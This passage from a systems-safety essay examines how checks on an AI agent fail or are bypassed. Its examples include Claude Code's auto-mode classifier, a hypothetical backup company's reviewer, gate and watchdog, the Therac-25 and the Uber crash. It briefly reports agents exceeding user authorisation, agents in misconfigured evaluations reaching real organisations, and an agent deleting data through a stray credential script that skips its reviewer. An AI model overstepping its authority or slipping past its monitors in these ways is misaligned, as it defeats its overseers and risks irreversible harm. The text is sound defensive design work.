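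Failing closed has also caused trouble in Claude Code's auto mode, blocking actions when nothing was wrong with them or the classifier. In earlier versions, an expired login token made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until the token was refreshed. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries the request once.

Auto mode fails open in one case. If a safety filter blocks the classifier's final review of a helper agent, the main agent still receives the helper's results, with a warning that they are unreviewed and not to be trusted, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is easier to defend than letting an action through, because the helper has already acted and the classifier will still check what the main agent does next. However, the protection depends on the main agent heeding the warning.

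### Answers that only look valid

A rule for missing results doesn't help when a faulty check still returns a result in the expected form, as Cloudflare's older proxy did when it returned scores of zero.

A stored answer can be out of date. Claude Code reuses the classifier's verdict on a network connection instead of asking each time. It drops an approval once new content enters the conversation, and drops all stored verdicts when the user changes the permission settings. Tying expiry to events is often better than using a fixed period, because the facts behind an approval may change within ten seconds or stay the same for days.

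A check can also rely on incomplete input. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block it from uploading changes. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction no longer has any effect on it if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

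Refusing is safer when a check can detect that its input is incomplete. For instance, the classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands. If the agent asks to delete everything in a folder and identifies the folder only by a variable filled in from that output, the classifier can't determine what would be deleted, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path. The backup company could do something similar by having the reviewer sign a hash of the catalogue entry it read. The gate would compare this with the hash of the full entry, and a mismatch would show that part of the text was lost on the way.

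Sometimes a program treats an error message as an answer. In older versions of Claude Code, if a helper agent's connection to the language model failed permanently, the main agent received the error text as the helper's result. This is why a reviewer's reply needs a strict format. If the gate only searches the reply for the word "approve", it will count "unable to approve or refuse: catalogue offline" as an approval.

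The most difficult case is a reviewer that has all the information it needs but judges badly. Anthropic tested the launch version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its user's authorisation, and the classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Monitoring only whether the classifier was running and how fast it replied would not have detected these errors.

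### Requests that a reviewer should refuse

To find out whether a reviewer still judges correctly, the company has to give it requests with known answers. The watchdog could regularly submit deletion requests that any competent reviewer would refuse, such as a request to delete the only backup made before a recorded fault. These requests should name decoy backups that hold worthless data, so that nothing is lost if the reviewer approves a request and the executor carries it out.

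A reviewer that approves everything will fail the first test. A partial decline takes more requests to detect, because even a good reviewer makes some mistakes. Suppose the reviewer normally approves 10% of difficult test requests, and a model update raises this to 50%. The watchdog sends 20 of these requests every day and stops deletions if the reviewer approves six or more. A reviewer at 50% would trip this rule on 98% of days, while one still at 10% would trip it on about 1%, or roughly once every three months.

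Tests of the reviewer should also include requests it ought to approve. Otherwise, a reviewer that refuses everything would get a perfect score, as Claude Code's auto mode would have while its token was expired.

Tests of the reviewer should also go through the gate, because a request sent directly to the reviewer can get the right answer even when the gate no longer calls the reviewer. The tests should vary so that the reviewer can't learn to recognise them, and some should contain malformed data. Google rolled out its new code to every region without a problem because no policy had yet used that code. A single test policy with a blank field would have crashed it in the first region.

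The watchdog holds a lease, a permission that it has to keep renewing. If it renews the lease only while the reviewer passes the latest of these tests, a valid lease shows both that the watchdog is running and that the reviewer recently judged known cases correctly. The watchdog needs a similar test. An engineer can delete a decoy by hand, without a token, and confirm that the watchdog raises the alarm.

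### How long to wait, and what to do meanwhile

How a service handles a timeout should depend on whether people can undo the action. Claude Code's auto mode goes further and skips the classifier for most file edits inside the user's project, partly because version control records them and the user can review them later. Such edits are easier to undo than a mistaken deletion of cloud storage, which may be permanent.

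The backup company can use the thirty-day holding area described earlier to split its own action in the same way:

| Action | Can it be undone? | How long the gate waits for the reviewer | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| List backups and estimate savings | Nothing to undo | No wait | Allows it |
| Move a backup to the holding area | Yes, for thirty days | Ten seconds | Allows up to three unreviewed moves a day and marks each for later review |
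| Erase a backup from the holding area | No | Up to a day | Refuses it |

The limit of three guards against an attacker who deliberately makes the reviewer time out. Without the limit, the attacker could fill the holding area with good backups and hope that nobody looked for thirty days. The gate should also refuse to erase anything it moved without a review until a reviewer has examined it.

Under these rules, the company has a reduced mode, a limited set of operations that remain available when a check is missing. Anthropic similarly advises Claude Code users to continue with read-only tasks if the classifier keeps failing, and return to the blocked action later. An agent in a reduced mode can often still do much of its work. For example, the backup agent could use an outage to work out which deletions would save the most money.

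Asking a person to decide is another option, though it may protect less than it seems to. Anthropic reports that before auto mode, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure users' mistakes. But an outage would bring many more prompts and make approval fatigue worse.

Retries can overload a slow service until it stops responding. If the agent tries each request three times, and the gate asks the reviewer three times for each try, one deletion can produce nine reviews. Google's recovery was slow in its larger regions because Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff. With this method, a program waits longer after every failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and adds a random amount so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment. After Cloudflare restored the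 bot file, a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, slowed its control panel for most of another hour.

A backlog is also a safety problem for the backup company. After a weekend outage, forty deletions may be waiting, some of them approved before the outage began. The gate should discard those approvals and send the requests back to the reviewer a few at a time.

### When neither service will start first

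Services that depend on each other's checks can run for months and then fail to restart after a power cut. Suppose the watchdog needs the gate's list of issued tokens before it can begin comparing them with the backups in storage, but the gate can't answer queries until it has a valid lease from the watchdog. While both are running, each has what it needs. Once both have stopped, neither can start again, because the watchdog is waiting for the list and the gate is waiting for the lease (a deadlock).

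The outages above included milder versions of this problem. Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to the control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare check that visitors were human, and that check had stopped loading. Customers who wanted to turn off a bot-blocking rule therefore had to get past another broken check first, unless they were already logged in.

To find such loops in advance, engineers can draw an arrow from every service to each one that it needs in order to start. If they can follow the arrows back to where they began, the system can deadlock. The services may still check one another in a ring while they run, provided that starting up requires less than acting does. The gate, for example, needs the lease to issue a token but not to show its old ones. With that change, the company can start its services in a fixed order:

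1. The gate starts in a mode in which it refuses every deletion but answers questions about past tokens.
2. The watchdog reads the tokens, compares them with the backups in storage and reports any that disappeared without permission.
3. The reviewer starts, and the watchdog submits its test requests. The gate accepts tokens for decoys only during this step.
4. If the results are good, the watchdog issues its first lease, and the gate begins to consider real deletions.
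5. The executor starts, checks which of its last tokens it had already used, and accepts new ones.
6. The agent starts last, so that it can't build up a queue of requests while the others are getting ready.

No decoy deletion can go through unless the executor is running, so at step 3 the test stops at the gate's decision. The full test, including the executor, can run once all the services are up.

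The company should rehearse a full restart by stopping all the services on purpose, because a new dependency can at any time create a loop that keeps them from starting. If that happens and nobody has rehearsed, an engineer under pressure may disable the lease.

### Responses for the backup services

Refusing a deletion is the right immediate response to most of these failures, but the follow-up depends on which service has failed and how:

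| Service | Condition | Effect | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Silent | No new requests arrive, and old backups accumulate | Warn staff when less than a few weeks of disk space remains |
| Proposer | Answering wrongly | It requests harmful deletions, perhaps repeatedly | Refuse them, and pause the agent after several refusals |
| Reviewer | Slow | An approval may be out of date when it arrives | Discard approvals more than a few minutes old and ask again |
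| Reviewer | Silent | The gate has no approval | Refuse erasures and switch to the reduced mode |
| Reviewer | Answering wrongly | Harmful deletions pass with valid signatures | Let the lease lapse when test requests fail, then review again everything still in the holding area |
| Gate | Silent | Nobody can get a token | Keep the executor idle and restart the gate in its refusing mode |
| Gate | Answering wrongly | It issues tokens that the reviewer did not approve | Have the executor verify the reviewer's signature and reject the token |
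| Executor | Silent | A deletion may or may not have happened | Look in storage before trying again |
| Executor | Answering wrongly | It deletes the wrong backup or reports a deletion that never happened | Have the watchdog stop it, and withdraw its credentials |
| Watchdog | Silent | The lease lapses and deletions stop within about a minute | Keep them stopped until the watchdog has compared storage with the issued tokens |
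| Watchdog | Answering wrongly | It keeps renewing the lease while backups disappear | Delete a decoy without a token at regular intervals, and stop deletions if no alarm follows |

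## When a check is removed or bypassed

The gate detects a missing response if the reviewer crashes, but no service reports an error if somebody removes the reviewer along with the code that calls it. Deletions may even go through faster.

The remaining services may also depend on the removed one in ways that nobody wrote down. An agent that often requests the wrong deletion can run for years without losing any data if a good reviewer blocks those requests. The company learns how bad the agent's requests were only after the reviewer is removed.

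### The Therac-25

The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces its history. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had a computer for convenience but could work without it. The Therac-20 also had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all of these protections.

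AECL also reused software from the older machines, including a fault that led to two of the overdoses, both in Tyler, Texas. The fault worked as follows:

1. The operator typed in the kind of beam and its energy, then moved the cursor to the command line, which marked the entry as complete.
2. The software began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back, corrected the entry and returned to the command line.
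4. The routine that set the magnets looked for corrections only at the start, so it missed this one.
5. Another routine used the corrected entry to position the turntable. The turntable now matched one kind of beam and the other settings matched another, and the software apparently had no check that compared them.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it, and then worked normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain ways of editing the entries caused this. New students triggered the fault because they made more mistakes and corrected them in unusual orders. The protective circuits kept the beam off each time, so the fault was only a nuisance.

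Every blown fuse was evidence of a software fault, but the hardware contained these faults so well that nobody had a pressing reason to look for the cause. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. When hospitals asked about possible overdoses, AECL said these were impossible. A Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

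As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration found the notice inadequate. The final plan contained more than twenty changes, and the redesigned machine had hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a coding error alone, because complex software will always contain another error. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone. The backup company should apply this to its agent's good record, because the agent earned it with a reviewer and a gate in place. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups they keep.

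### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a computer-controlled car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two protections that Uber had removed.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had installed its own driving system and deactivated both Volvo features. Uber officials said the Volvo and Uber systems were incompatible, according to Streetsblog (2019). Uber had also moved to a single operator in each test car, who had to watch the road, monitor the driving system and report unusual events on a tablet.

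| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the system did not predict that she would cross |
| 1.2 seconds | The system predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before braking, without alerting the operator |
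| 0.2 seconds | The pause ended. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel at 39 miles per hour |

Uber had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The design also ruled out full braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Both choices relied on somebody else being ready to brake. The Volvo's own automatic braking was off and there was no second person in the car, so the only backup was an operator who was distracted.

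The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. It also found that deactivating the Volvo's systems without fully replacing them "removed a layer of safety redundancy". Incompatibility may have been a good reason to switch them off, since two programs controlling the same brakes can interfere with each other, but it didn't justify driving on public roads without an equivalent. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's systems available again and allowed its own system to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision.

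### Why workers defeat machine guards

AECL and Uber chose to leave protections out, whereas factory workers often disable protections that are already on the machine. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that the German accident insurers ran from 2020 to 2022. The 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists, estimated on average that 27% of machines in the companies they knew had a defeated safeguard, 17% temporarily and 10% permanently.

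In an earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 specialists and investigated about 200 machines. The headline estimate of bypassing was 37%, which DGUV's announcement applies to machines and KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies to protective devices. Both surveys rely on estimates, and the later one recruited some of its respondents through social media, so the fall from 37% to 27% is weak evidence that bypassing has declined.

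The evidence is clearer on why people defeat safeguards than on how often they do. In the later survey, 63% of respondents said that people most often defeated safeguards while finding and clearing faults, 52% while setting up or adjusting a machine, and 51% while repairing it. These jobs often require a worker to watch the machine move, which a closed guard can prevent. KANBrief notes that many machines, including recent ones, provide no safe way to do this work.

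These are false refusals, in which the guard blocks a legitimate task and the worker gets around it. A better machine would have a setting for this work, such as one that runs the machine slowly with the guard open and stops it when the worker releases a button. The backup company has a similar problem when an engineer needs to debug the executor. Without a separate store of disposable backups to practise on, the engineer will probably borrow the real password.

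About half of the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, 37% of respondents reported an accident because of them, compared with 18% elsewhere. Some of that difference may come from company size, since small firms were more tolerant. Among respondents, 21% had seen a machine manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard, and some machines arrived with a substitute for the part that operates the switch, like the spare magnet mentioned at the start. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards.

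### How a check disappears from an AI deployment

An AI deployment can lose a check during ordinary work, without an attacker, if the agent gains a second path to the executor's credentials. For example, an engineer clearing a full disk might write a script that contains the storage password and leave it in a folder the agent can read. If the agent uses the script to delete a backup, the deletion bypasses the reviewer and the gate, which keep running and produce normal-looking logs. The watchdog can detect the missing backup, but only after the deletion.

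The company's diagram of its services won't show this path. To look for it, the company can check whether the storage system allows more than one account to delete backups, and search its scripts for copies of the password. Changing the password regularly limits how long a forgotten copy works.

A check can also stay bypassed because nobody removes an old exception. During an outage, the company might let deletions in a folder called "temporary" skip the reviewer, then leave the exception in place after the outage ends. Eight months later, a colleague who has never heard of the exception moves some old backups into the folder, where they can be deleted without review. The company can avoid this by giving every exception an expiry date that the gate enforces, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it.

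Replacing a reviewer can also remove much of its protection, even if the new one answers in the same format. Suppose a company switches to a smaller model to save money, and the new model misses 30% of harmful requests instead of 10%. If ten harmful requests arrive each year, three get through instead of one, while every service still appears healthy. A more capable model can also weaken the check if it shares more of the agent's mistakes. In LogAct, the logged agent system described earlier, Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote the voting rules for types of voter rather than individual voters, so a replacement can start voting at once. This helps after a crash, but a weaker replacement's vote counts as much as the original's.

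Finally, a test environment often lacks production's checks because its data are worthless. This is safe only while nothing in the environment can reach anything valuable. In 2026, AI developers including Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations. The backup company's test environment must therefore have its own passwords, which the production storage rejects, and no network connection to production.

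### Taking each service out of the ring

The company can work out in advance what removing each check would do. It starts with the ring in which the executor also verifies the reviewer's signature. That ring's cut sets for deleting the last good copy were {proposer, reviewer}, {gate, reviewer} and {executor}.

| Service removed | If the others still demand proof | If somebody adapts the system to run without it | Cut sets after the change |
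|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | No requests arrive | A script requests the deletion of every backup over 90 days old | {reviewer}, {executor} |
| Reviewer | The gate refuses every request | The gate and executor stop asking for its signature | {proposer}, {gate}, {executor} |
| Gate | The executor refuses every request | The reviewer sends its approvals straight to the executor | {reviewer}, {executor} |
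| Executor | Nobody can delete anything | The agent gets the storage password | {proposer} |
| Watchdog | Its lease lapses and deletions stop | The gate stops checking the lease | {proposer, reviewer}, {gate, reviewer}, {executor} |

Planted text can't mislead a script that replaces the AI agent, but the script will request the deletion of the last good copy as part of its normal work, since that copy is over 90 days old. A mistaken approval from the reviewer is then enough to lose the copy.

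Removing the gate would do more damage than its row in the table shows, because the table covers only the last good copy, which already met the gate's fixed conditions. The age limit and restore tests would no longer protect newer backups, and the watchdog's lease would have no effect because the gate was the service that checked it.

Removing the watchdog doesn't change the combinations of failures (cut sets) that can cause a single deletion, so a company that analysed only that harm might conclude that it didn't need a watchdog. But a faulty executor could then cause the loss of every backup, which previously required the watchdog to fail too.

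### Demanding proof

The second column of the table depends on how the company writes its rules. Consider two versions of the gate's rule:

- Issue a token unless the reviewer has refused.
- Issue a token only if the reviewer has signed an approval.

These rules give the same results as long as the reviewer answers every request in time. If someone removes the reviewer, the first rule allows every deletion that meets the gate's other conditions, and the second allows none. The watchdog's lease already works like the second rule, whereas an alarm would work like the first. The ring blocks deletions after someone removes a check only if every link requires positive proof from the one before it.

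In LogAct's "on by default" setting, the system commits actions without any votes. An administrator can change the voting rule by adding one entry to the log. In one experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues started an agent with no voters, and every attack succeeded. After 312 seconds they added a voter with fixed rules and required its vote, which blocked the attacks. They did this to show how easily an administrator can add protection to a running agent, but one entry could also remove it. LogAct accepts such entries only from privileged administrators, and the log records each one.

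Somebody can delete the code that requires proof. If the gate no longer requires the reviewer's signature, the executor still rejects the token because the signature is missing, so an engineer would have to change both programs to bypass the reviewer. The executor's own checks have no similar backup, so the company should guard changes to that program most closely.

An untested model swapped in as the reviewer can still provide valid proof. The company could prevent this by giving each version of the reviewer its own signing key, issued only after that version passes the 200 test requests.

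### Taking a part out on purpose

AI researchers often run ablations, in which they remove one component of a system and measure how the rest performs. He and Yu did this with their reviewer panel, and Yang and colleagues did it with their four-part guard. Without its threat watcher, the guard made more mistakes of both kinds. However, the published percentages correspond to only three more harmful cases let through (16 of 88 instead of 13), a difference that could easily be chance.

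These experiments measure what a component contributes, but they don't test whether a running system would stop if the component vanished, because the researchers ran each reduced version as a working system. The company needs both kinds of test. It can run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the five services with its own keys and decoy backups.

For the first test, an engineer switches off one service and submits a mixture of requests. If anything disappears from storage, one of the remaining services isn't checking for proof. The engineer then repeats the test for each of the other services. The engineer should also repeat it after every release, because an update can accidentally remove a check.

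For the second, the engineer replaces a service with a dummy that approves everything and submits the 200 harmful requests. Suppose the results are:

| Checks in place | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and gate | 12 of 200 |
| Reviewer, with a dummy in place of the gate's conditions | 20 of 200 |
| Gate, with a dummy in place of the reviewer | 120 of 200 |

The gate's conditions stop only eight more requests when the reviewer is working, but they stop 80 without it. A check's value depends on what else is working, so the company should also measure it with the others disabled. Such a test can reveal faults that another check has been hiding, the way the Therac-20's hardware did. In daily operation, the gate's refusals can be signs of a fault, like the blown fuses in Chicago, so somebody should look for the cause of each unexpected one.

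### Removal as a design change

A company that wants to save money may be tempted to remove a check that never blocks anything, but that record is weaker evidence than it seems that the check is unnecessary. If a check has correctly approved 1,000 requests and never needed to refuse one, the true share of harmful requests could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 requests a year, that would be about 30 harmful ones.

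The company should therefore treat removing a check as a design change, and do the same when it replaces a model, grants an exception or gives someone a new password. Before the change, an engineer would write down which harm the check prevents and which services rely on it, work out the new cut sets, and run the sandbox tests on the new arrangement. A second engineer would approve the result. This takes time, so minor changes that can't affect a deletion should go through a shorter process. Otherwise, engineers will have the same reason to avoid the procedure that factory workers have to defeat a guard.

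The engineer can do this properly only if the original designers explained their choices. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't undo them by accident. The note beside the executor's signature check might read: "This check protects us if the gate is faulty. It looks redundant because the gate checks the signature too."

Some removals will bypass this process, so the company also needs a way to notice them. Leveson describes safety-critical systems whose operators can turn off alarms without leaving any sign, so a new operator may not know they are off. The executor could record which proofs it verified for each deletion, and the watchdog could compare the daily totals of deletions and reviews. Forty deletions and no reviews would mean that the reviewer was no longer part of the system, even if no service had reported an error.

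When a check has to be out of service for a while, the company can copy the railways, which clamp the switches by hand and slow the trains before running without an interlocking. If the reviewer is unavailable for a week, an engineer could read and sign each request instead, using a separate key that expires after seven days. During that week, the gate would allow moves to the holding area but block all deletions.
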